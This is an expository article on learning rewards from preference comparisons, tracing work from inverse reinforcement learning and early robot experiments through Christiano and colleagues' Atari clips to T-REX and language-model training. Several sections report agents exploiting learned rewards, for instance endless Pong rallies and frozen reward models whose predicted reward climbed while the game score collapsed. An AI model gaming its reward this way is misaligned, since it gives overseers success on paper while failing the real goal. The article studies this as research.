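# Learning rewards from preference comparisons: from imitation learning to language generation

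## Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Learning rewards from preference comparisons is a machine learning method for training a system on a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. A person, or a program standing in for one, picks the better of two examples of behaviour. A neural network learns from many such choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and the system is then trained to score well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. The name now in common use, reinforcement learning from human feedback, appeared about a decade later.

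Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and video games, and later to language models, the programs behind chatbots. When judges compare two clips of a robot, an experimenter has usually cut them to the same length. Two chatbot answers usually differ in length, because the chatbot determines where each one stops.

### Policies, rewards and returns

As an example, a small wheeled robot moves along a corridor of five squares, with a charging dock on the fifth. The state is the robot's current square, and the actions are to move left or right. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, either outright or by giving each action a probability. Each action normally moves the robot to the next square in that direction, but sometimes its wheels slip and it stays in the same state.

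A reward is a number assigned to a single step. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the dock adds 10. A robot that starts on the second square and reaches the dock by moving right three times produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, 10 − 3 = 7. If the robot first moves left to the wall, it needs five moves and the return is 5.

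Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, a rule for where runs begin, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return weights a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so with γ = 1, as in the corridor, it is the plain sum of the rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning is the search, largely by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return.

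All of this assumes that someone has supplied the rewards. That is easy for a corridor, but *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as a case where it is not. A driver trades off the distance to the car ahead, the distance to the curb, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other factors, and a reward function must give each an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not think they could write down the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

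### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Showing a task is often easier than specifying it. A demonstration is an example of behaviour, good or mediocre, for the learner to learn from. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes two main ways of using demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy the demonstrator's actions, much as one would train it to label photographs. Each recorded state is an input, and the action the demonstrator took there is its label. Training raises the probability that the policy gives to that action, without using a reward.

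Errors compound in cloning. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in states that the demonstrator visited. Over T steps, that would make about Tε errors. But the first error may carry the robot to a state that no demonstration covers, and there the policy may get every remaining step wrong, up to T of them. The worst case is therefore of order T²ε errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out this bound. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, it gives about ten errors per run, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. The paper's remedy, DAgger, requires an expert who is available during training. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and those answers are added to the training data.

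*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic bound, which for more than a decade was thought to apply to cloning in general, depends on the training method and the expert. The analysis assumes that the network can represent the expert, uses the same parameters at every step, and is trained on the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the shortfall in return then grows only linearly with the length of the task, and it does not grow with length at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. For experts who vary their actions, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in the worst case.

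Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the observed behaviour and then trains a policy on that reward. Its advantage is that a reward can carry over to situations where a copied action would be useless. In highway driving, for example, Abbeel and Ng note that the traffic is different every time.

In their own algorithm, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights put the expert ahead by more than a small margin. Some mixture of the policies it has found then accumulates nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so its return is close to the expert's under any weights of bounded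 size, including the unknown true ones. The guarantee covers only performance, and the algorithm may never find the expert's actual reward.

Demonstrations alone don't determine a reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Choosing among them requires something besides the observations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, since it gives all policies the same return and so makes them all optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

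Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences between rewards matter, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. If the corridor has a side room that the demonstrator never enters, a reward that heavily penalizes crossing the doorway fits the demonstrations as well as one that ignores the doorway. Yet the two rewards may lead to opposite behaviour in a robot placed inside the room. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that an inferred reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still give equal returns to two inferior policies, even when one is far worse than the other.

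The second weakness appears when the demonstrator performs poorly, because most inverse methods search for a reward under which the demonstrations look optimal or nearly so. If the person steering the corridor robot always backs up once before heading for the dock, the method will tend to find a reward that makes backing up worthwhile, and a policy trained on that reward will back up too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw, because a learner that understood what the demonstrator was trying to do should be able to do it better.

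The popular maximum-entropy methods, which Gleave and Toyer explain, reduce the problem by modelling the demonstrator as someone who seeks a high return but acts partly at random. This accounts for occasional mistakes as noise, but habitual mistakes do not look random. Brown, Goo and colleagues argue that these methods still limit the learner to the demonstrator's level of performance.

### Preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

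A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better than the other. Unlike a demonstration, it provides information about bad behaviour as well as good. A single strict preference rules out the all-zero reward, under which the two behaviours would tie. The judge also does not need to be able to perform the task. Zhang and colleagues mention simulated non-human bodies with many joints, which people can hardly steer but can watch and judge. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do, and that a comparison lets them judge the machine's behaviour directly.

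Researchers disagree about whether comparisons also take less effort to provide than demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues say that comparisons are much easier to provide, while Gleave and Toyer say that they require more mental effort from the user. Both can be right, for different tasks. A carmaker can record its customers' driving without any extra work from them, whereas every comparison takes somebody's attention. With a chatbot, the demonstration takes more work because somebody has to write a good answer.

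To learn from comparisons one needs a link between scores and judgements. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If behaviour A has score R(A) and behaviour B has score R(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37. Under the model, the probability that a judge picks A is then 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and scores of 4 and 2 give 0.88.

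A reward model is a network trained to produce such scores. For each comparison in the data, training computes the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred behaviour beats the other).

In the example, if the judge picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge picked B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step adjusts the two scores to lower the loss. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the judge didn't pick, which was 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If judges pick A 73 times in 100, the adjustments balance out and the scores settle when A's score is 1 higher than B's.

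The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1, so a score means nothing on its own. The model also assumes that judges disagree at the same rate on any two pairs with the same gap in score, even if one pair is much harder to tell apart than the other.

Scores for whole behaviours still have to be turned into rewards for single steps, which reinforcement learning can use. In work on robots, the reward model usually assigns a reward to every step, and the sum of these rewards, called the return, serves as the score. *Preference Comparisons*, a documentation page for the software library imitation, describes the result as a binary classifier that predicts a preference from the difference between two returns. The sum is one possible aggregation function, a rule for combining per-step rewards into one score for the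 sequence, and an average would be another.

The judge never sees or comments on the per-step rewards. A return of 2 over three steps may come from rewards of 2, 0, 0 or 0.5, 0.5, 1, and a single comparison cannot distinguish them. Adding the same constant to every step's reward also changes no prediction, provided that both behaviours have the same number of steps. The reward model learns to compare finished behaviours but is used to train a policy, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a model that compares behaviours well may still lead to a poor policy.

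### Text generation in the same terms

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It reads a text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process. In its example, the first state is the prompt "The color of the sky". The model's first action is the token "is", which makes the next state "The color of the sky is". The action "blue" then makes the state "The color of the sky is blue".

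The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The language model is the policy. The state has to hold the whole text because, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, the last token alone carries too little of the history for the process to be Markov. The episode ends when the model picks the end token, and nothing after it earns any reward. In practice, a length limit can also end the episode, and *Hista and Numca* (2026) includes this second stopping rule in its definition.

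A language model is first trained to predict the next token in texts that people wrote, and later fine-tuned on example answers. Sun and van der Schaar class both stages as behavioural cloning. Human writers are variable demonstrators, since they can continue the same opening words in many ways, so the more favourable of the bounds that Foster and colleagues prove does not automatically apply to them.

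The reward has to be designed, and the standard choice is to give none until the end of the response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives every token zero reward except the end token, which earns the score of the finished response, and uses no discounting. Sun and van der Schaar observe that without discounting (γ = 1), a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300. Discounting would make longer correct answers worth less: with γ = 0.999, a final reward of 1 would be worth about 0.74 after 300 tokens and 0.05 after 3,000.

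When the reward comes only at the end, one can also treat the entire response as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) describes both formulations. In the single-action version, the state is the prompt and the episode ends after one action. Papers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-by-token version reduces to a bandit problem anyway, because appending a token involves no chance and each state contains everything that came before. That seems right as a description of what training maximizes, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reward for each token might still help the model learn faster, since a single score at the end doesn't show which of 500 tokens earned it.

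A robot task lacks several of these features. The corridor robot's wheels may slip, and the exact result of a robot's action is generally unknown in advance, whereas appending a token always has the same known result. The contrast weakens once a model's output has effects outside the text. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024), the model writes commands, a program executes them, and an environment returns the next state.

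A robot's state also usually includes only current information, such as positions and speeds, and not how the robot got there. Two clips of a robot may begin in quite different places, while two texts being compared normally answer the same prompt, an assumption that *From r to Q* (2024) makes explicit.

A language model also differs from the corridor robot in that it can stop at any step by producing an end token, whether after three words or three thousand. The robot has no stop action. Its run ends when it reaches the dock or time runs out, so it can change the run's length only by moving differently.

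## Comparing short clips of robot and game behaviour

The first systems that learned from preference comparisons solved small problems, such as getting a robot through a maze, and most of the experiments used a program in place of a human judge. Some designers had the judge compare whole runs, while others used short stretches of a run, single actions or entire conversations.

### Early systems with linear scores

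*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) proposed a way to train robot swarms. The desired behaviour is defined for the whole swarm, so an engineer usually doesn't know how to reward a single robot or demonstrate its part. But she can watch two attempts and tell which went better.

Training runs in a loop. The robot carries out a policy for a fixed number of steps, and the expert ranks this run against earlier ones. A program fits a score to all the rankings so far. The robot uses that score to evaluate dozens of new policies without consulting the expert, then shows her the most promising one. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour keeps the search from settling on one kind of policy too early.

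The score is linear, like the reward in Abbeel and Ng's work on driving. A program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into fewer than 1,000 typical situations and measures the share of each run that the robot spent in each one. Every situation has a weight, and a run's score is the sum of the shares multiplied by their weights. This sum equals the average weight per step, so the aggregation function is an average.

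With only two features, chosen by hand, it is easy to see what a comparison does. Suppose a robot's score is w₁ times the share of time it moves forward plus w₂ times the share of time it touches a wall. In run A the robot moves 60% of the time and touches a wall 30% of the time. In run B the figures are 40% and 10%. If the expert prefers B, then

0.4w₁ + 0.1w₂ > 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂,

which simplifies to w₁ + w₂ < 0. Doubling both weights changes no ranking, so only the direction of the point (w₁, w₂) from the origin matters, and this answer rules out half of the 360 degrees. Next the expert prefers run C, with 50% moving and 20% touching, to run D, with 30% and 20%. It follows that w₁ > 0. The two answers together leave 45 degrees. Everywhere in that range, moving is good, touching a wall is bad, and a second of touching costs more than a second of moving earns.

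Many weights still fit the expert's preferences. Akrour and colleagues choose the smallest weights that score every preferred run at least one point above the alternative. They allow violations, with a penalty, in case the expert contradicts herself. If the penalty is high enough, the weights in the example are w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −10.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved the choice of the next run to show the expert. Any new run splits the remaining weights into those that rank it above the best run so far and those that rank it below. The expert's answer eliminates one group, so it is most informative when the split is even. In the example, a good question is whether 24 percentage points more moving make up for 10 points more touching, because the answer cuts the 45 degrees almost exactly in half. APRIL also favours runs that are likely to be good, because it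 learns the weights only as a means to finding a good policy.

These methods needed few answers. In the 2011 maze experiment, the robot reached its goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, while a search guided by the expert's rankings alone needed 140. APRIL took about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated cancer treatment problem and on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. However, the "expert" in all these experiments was a fixed rule that, unlike a person, never got tired or chose the wrong option by accident.

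In mountain car, a run ended when the car reached the top, and the rule preferred the car that got there soonest. But the score was based on shares of time, not on how long the run lasted. A car that took twice as long and divided its time in the same way would get the same score, so no choice of weights can express a fixed penalty for each step. APRIL learned the task anyway, presumably because fast and slow runs also differ in how the car spends its time.

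In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected to whole runs for a different reason, which is that they are hard for a person to assess. Their method shows two short runs of equal length that begin in the same state. Most lasted 10 or 20 steps, but those on a bicycle-balancing task lasted 300, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

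The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. It does not infer a reward. To choose a question, one version draws two policies that fit the answers so far and looks for a starting state from which they behave differently. A slower version estimates how much each possible question would change the probabilities it gives to candidate policies. On mountain car, 50 questions chosen the slower way did as well as more than 500 random ones, but on the bicycle and on a swinging two-link robot, choosing questions carefully helped little. The expert was again a program. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state.

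Cheng et al. (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, compare single actions, the smallest unit. According to Akrour and colleagues, the program tries every action in each state, follows the current policy to the end of the run, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. Wilson and colleagues point out that this method involves no expert and relies on a known reward. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, still favour rankings because in many real problems numerical rewards are missing or people make them up to satisfy the algorithm.

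### An early application to conversation

*Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) applied comparisons to dialogue five years before the work on Atari games. The aim was to build a system that was a good listener, a goal with no obvious formula. *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (Sugiyama, 2016) describes the method in detail.

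The data were 1,259 conversations in which one person talked and another listened. The researchers labelled each sentence with one of 32 dialogue acts, such as a greeting, a question or a statement about oneself, and ignored the words. Conversations averaged about 54 acts. Two annotators then rated every conversation from 1 to 7 on how well they would have felt listened to.

The researchers derived the comparisons from the ratings rather than having anyone compare two conversations directly. They used comparisons because a strict annotator may give a 3 where a generous one gives a 6, even if both would put the conversations in the same order. Pairing the conversations also produced more data, with 700 rated conversations yielding 149,515 pairs.

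The program assigns a reward to each step from one of the speaker's acts to the next. It uses these rewards to compute a value for each of the listener's acts, looking two steps ahead, and adds up the values over the conversation without correcting for the conversation's length. Whenever the totals rank a pair of conversations in the wrong order, the program adjusts the rewards.

The method reached a correlation of 0.20 when trained on one annotator's ratings and tested on the other's, close to the 0.21 correlation between the two annotators' ratings. A fairer test included only the conversations on which the annotators differed by at most one point. The method reached 0.36 on this test, far below the annotators' 0.82. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which could use only the highly rated conversations, reached 0.29 on the same test and about zero on the full data. Sugiyama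 evaluated the method only on recorded conversations, so these figures don't measure whether a system trained this way would be pleasant to talk to.

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention an even older method that used pairwise preferences, which Freire da Silva and colleagues published in 2006. It required a person to judge new behaviour after every round of training. Sugiyama and colleagues thought the method needed far too many judgements to be usable outside simulations.

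### Short clips and neural networks

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge fresh behaviour throughout training, and limited the time this took by showing them only short clips. Their system also replaced linear scores with neural networks, which could learn from the pixels of an Atari game. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time.

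Three processes run at once, without waiting for each other. In the first, the policy plays the game or controls the simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward predicted by the reward model. The second takes pairs of clips from these runs and sends them to a person to compare. The third trains the reward model on the person's answers. The reward therefore changes while the policy trains on it, and the person compares clips from a policy that is still changing.

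The clips last 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, in the Atari games. Both clips in a pair have the same number of steps. Unlike the runs that Wilson and colleagues compared, the two clips usually begin in different states, so one may show an agent that was already in a better position.

Under their instructions, contractors were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and disregard how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. They could also call a tie, which the program recorded as half a vote for each clip, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the program dropped the pair. An answer took three to five seconds on average.

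The reward model assigns a reward to each step based on the agent's observation and action at that step or, in Atari games, on the last four frames. A clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the undiscounted sum of its steps' rewards.

Many comparisons together can show which moments matter. In Pong, for example, an evaluator will prefer clips in which the opponent misses the ball over many different clips in which nothing happens. The easiest way for the network to fit those preferences is to give high rewards to the frames around the miss.

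Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips grows, but a contractor can press the wrong key even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability, the prediction becomes 0.9P + 0.05. If clip A's return is 10 points above clip B's and the judge picks B, the loss is about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake can distort the rewards much less.

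The reward is the average output of an ensemble of networks, three in most experiments. Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, in which some appear several times and others not at all. The program puts the networks' outputs on a common scale before averaging them. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip will be preferred, and sends out the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

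Finally, the program shifts and rescales the rewards so that their mean is zero and their spread is constant. The shift doesn't change any prediction, because the clips in a pair are equally long, but it would matter if a policy could make its episodes longer or shorter.

### What the comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues hid each benchmark task's reward function from the agent and used it to measure the agent's success. On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because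 it gives early credit to behaviour that usually leads to a reward.

Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than the program's, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient. They worked better than the program's for Ant, a four-legged robot, because the contractors had instructions to put standing upright first, and this guided the robot better than the bonus for staying upright in the benchmark's own reward. The human results deserve some caution because each comes from a single training run and the authors judged the clips for two of the eight tasks.

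Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, about five hours of work per game. Agents trained on the program's answers came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but never did on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human answers, the Q\*bert agent failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

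The method is mainly meant for tasks that have no reward function. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the one-legged robot learned to do backflips one after another, landing upright each time. With another 800, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results from videos. I would not take the backflip as proof that any user could train a robot in an hour, but writing a reward function for it would have been difficult.

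The cost of human time was no longer the main obstacle. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

### Why the comparisons have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their system one at a time to see which mattered. Choosing questions by disagreement was of doubtful value, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. On the robot tasks, agents learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from the same number of comparisons of clips.

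Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Judges needed some time to understand even a short clip, and after that the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. To make good use of the judges' attention, the researchers chose roughly the shortest clips for which this proportionality held.

Training the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

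In Pong, a reward model trained only on comparisons collected at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any. This led to extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* explains that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball. Early clips therefore probably show many lost points and few won ones, and a model can predict the judge's choices well by learning that losing a point is bad. A policy that rallies endlessly without scoring does well under that reward. Comparisons between clips of these rallies and clips of won points would have corrected the model.

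Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that even a reward model from a completed, successful run is unsafe to reuse. They froze such models and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The predicted reward climbed while the actual game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour to which the model gave too much reward. Agents trained with the frozen model did not do significantly better in any game, although that model had learned from all the answers collected in the earlier run.

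These experiments support collecting comparisons during training. When the policy finds a new way to get undeserved reward, the behaviour appears in the clips and a judge can rank it lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

However, more comparisons from the same judges correct the reward model's errors but not the judges' own. In the 2018 experiments with Pong and Breakout, the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

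Another practical drawback is that people have to be available while the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the contractors' uneven hours had concentrated their answers in a few phases of training, and that this was partly why human feedback did worse than the program's feedback.

### Removing episodes of variable length

In many standard tasks, the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends. A walking robot's episode stops when it falls over, and a game stops when the player has lost every life. Christiano and colleagues explain in an appendix to their 2017 paper that they removed all such endings because they wanted human feedback to be the only source of information about the goal. These endings reveal something about the task even when the reward is hidden. For instance, if falling cuts off a stream of positive rewards, a robot can learn to stay on its feet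 although no judge has ever preferred standing to falling.

In the robot tasks, episodes continued after a fall, and the true reward included a penalty for as long as the robot was outside the permitted range. The agent had to learn about this penalty from comparisons. The Atari games still restarted when they ended, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or finished a game, so it experienced one continuous episode. When a program judged the clips, it counted the end of a game as a penalty, except in Pong.

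The decision made the experiment cleaner, and it also removed length as a factor. The judge compared clips of equal length, and the policy could not gain reward by ending an episode early or prolonging it. Adding a constant to every reward would not have changed the ranking of policies. The success of summed rewards in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of how they behave when the agent decides how long to continue.

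Seaquest shows how the change could hurt performance. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues, who kept the continuous episodes, report that their agents never learned to surface. Running out of air brought only a small penalty and a new game, and the agent more than made up for the penalty by shooting enemies instead of surfacing. With a learned reward, the agent scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm with the true reward.

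Using comparisons was part of the trouble in Seaquest. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting an enemy, but a judge who prefers one clip to another does not say by how much. The judge gives the same answer whether a 10-point clip is compared with an 11-point clip or a 100-point clip. The reward model can learn the difference only from other comparisons that include clips with rewards in between.

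### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are of little use when all the clips look equally bad. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. An agent that starts by moving at random almost never does this, so the judge has no reason to prefer one clip over another. Ibarz and colleagues solved this by starting with demonstrations from an expert game tester, with three to nine games' worth for each title.

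The policy first learns to imitate the tester. Comparisons of its clips then train the reward model, and reinforcement learning uses that model to improve the policy. An extra term in the loss keeps favouring the tester's actions in the states the tester visited. In one version, the program also generates comparisons without a judge by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the tester and marking the tester's as better.

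Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, whatever the number of comparisons. Agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Pong and Enduro, the agents surpassed human performance, which they could not have done by imitation alone.

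The gains depended on the tester's skill. In Enduro, the tester played rather poorly, and the demonstrations held the agent back. In Breakout, the automatic comparisons did harm because the tester never used the best strategy, tunnelling through the bricks to bounce the ball around behind them. Marking every clip of the tester as better than the agent's reintroduces a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, which does badly with poor demonstrators. In Private Eye, by contrast, comparisons of the agent's own clips made it worse than plain imitation, and only the automatic comparisons with the tester's play reversed the loss.

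## Ranked demonstrations and doing better than the demonstrator

One can compare demonstrations with each other, instead of ranking a demonstrator above the learner as Ibarz and colleagues tried. If someone makes twelve poor attempts at a task and ranks them, the differences between her worst and best attempts give clues to what she was trying to do. A learner may then be able to continue that improvement beyond her best attempt.

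In 2019, Brown and colleagues built T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) on this idea. A person ranks a small set of demonstrations, a reward model learns from the ranking, and a policy trains on that reward with no further human input. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, so ranking them takes at most 66 comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues, whose experiments serve as the benchmark for T-REX, used 3,400 comparisons, collected while the agent trained. T-REX also works from a recording of the states, such as a video, without the demonstrator's actions.

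### From a ranking to pairs of clips

T-REX trains its reward model on pairs of clips in the same way as Christiano and colleagues, but nobody looks at the clips to label them. It picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a clip from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.

Cutting the runs into clips produces many more training examples. A run of 1,000 steps contains 951 different clips of 50 steps, so two runs yield about 900,000 pairs of clips and twelve runs about 60 million. T-REX samples a few thousand of these. But some labels are wrong, because the better of two Pong players may lose a point in the sampled clip. The method relies on these errors averaging out, which happens if the better run is also better in most of its parts.

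The sampling rules differ between tasks, and each makes its own assumption:

- **Simulated robots.** T-REX draws 5,000 pairs of clips, each 50 steps long, from anywhere in the two runs. This assumes that the time within a run doesn't matter, which is reasonable for a robot that does nothing but run forward.
- **Seven of the eight Atari games.** T-REX draws 6,000 pairs. Both clips have the same length, between 50 and 100 observations, and the clip from the better run starts no earlier than the clip from the worse run. If the worse clip starts at observation 400, the better one starts at 400 or later. This assumes that players make progress over time. Late in a game of Breakout, for example, even a weak player has cleared some bricks, so a late clip of a weak game may look better than an early clip of a strong one.
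- **Enduro.** Agents trained with short clips failed to score any points, so T-REX compares whole races, in 2,000 pairs. It removes up to five frames from the start of each race and then keeps only one frame in every three to six. This assumes that the ranking is reliable only for the race as a whole and that the dropped frames contain little of importance. Nothing in this rule makes the two sides equally long.

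Brown and colleagues found that the rule about starting times worked better than choosing clips at random, and they suggest that it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. As a side effect, anything on the screen that changes with time can probably earn reward, even if it doesn't matter, because the better clip tends to come from later in a game.

The researchers also covered the score and the number of remaining lives, since the network might otherwise have learned to infer the ranking from them. In some games they covered other indicators too, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

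### Results on robots and Atari games

For the robot tests, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved copies of it during training, and kept only runs from the poorer copies. They ranked these runs by true return. The goal was to move forward as fast as possible, and they measured the distance covered.

When T-REX learned from the nine worst runs of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its agent covered 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration. With 24 runs, the agent covered 143.4 units and the best demonstration 89.9, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1. T-REX also beat its demonstrations in all three tests with Hopper, a one-legged robot. It failed with the four-legged Ant when it learned from 40 demonstrations, covering 7.3 units compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

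Each Atari game had twelve demonstrations, again from partly trained agents. The table gives game scores, with the best demonstration first. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which paid online workers ranked the same demonstrations. Each T-REX score is the average for the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's typical performance.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Workers' accuracy on pairs | T-REX, workers' ranking |
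|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It also beat two imitation methods in seven games each. One was a form of behavioural cloning, and the other was GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

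T-REX's highest score is weak evidence that it had inferred the demonstrator's goal. In Q\*bert, the agent reached a very high score by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. Yet Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward matched actual scores poorly on new runs of the game.

The agent scored nothing in Hero, where a player must find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. In Pong, the learned reward favoured longer games that ended without a clear win or loss. All twelve demonstrators had lost, so the better ones had presumably kept the ball in play for longer. Giving both clips the same length did not stop the reward from favouring long games, because frames from a long rally can still earn more reward than frames from a quick defeat.

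T-REX scored higher than the method of Ibarz and colleagues in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. However, T-REX used about a fiftieth as many comparisons, and the demonstrations Ibarz and colleagues had were on average 38 times better.

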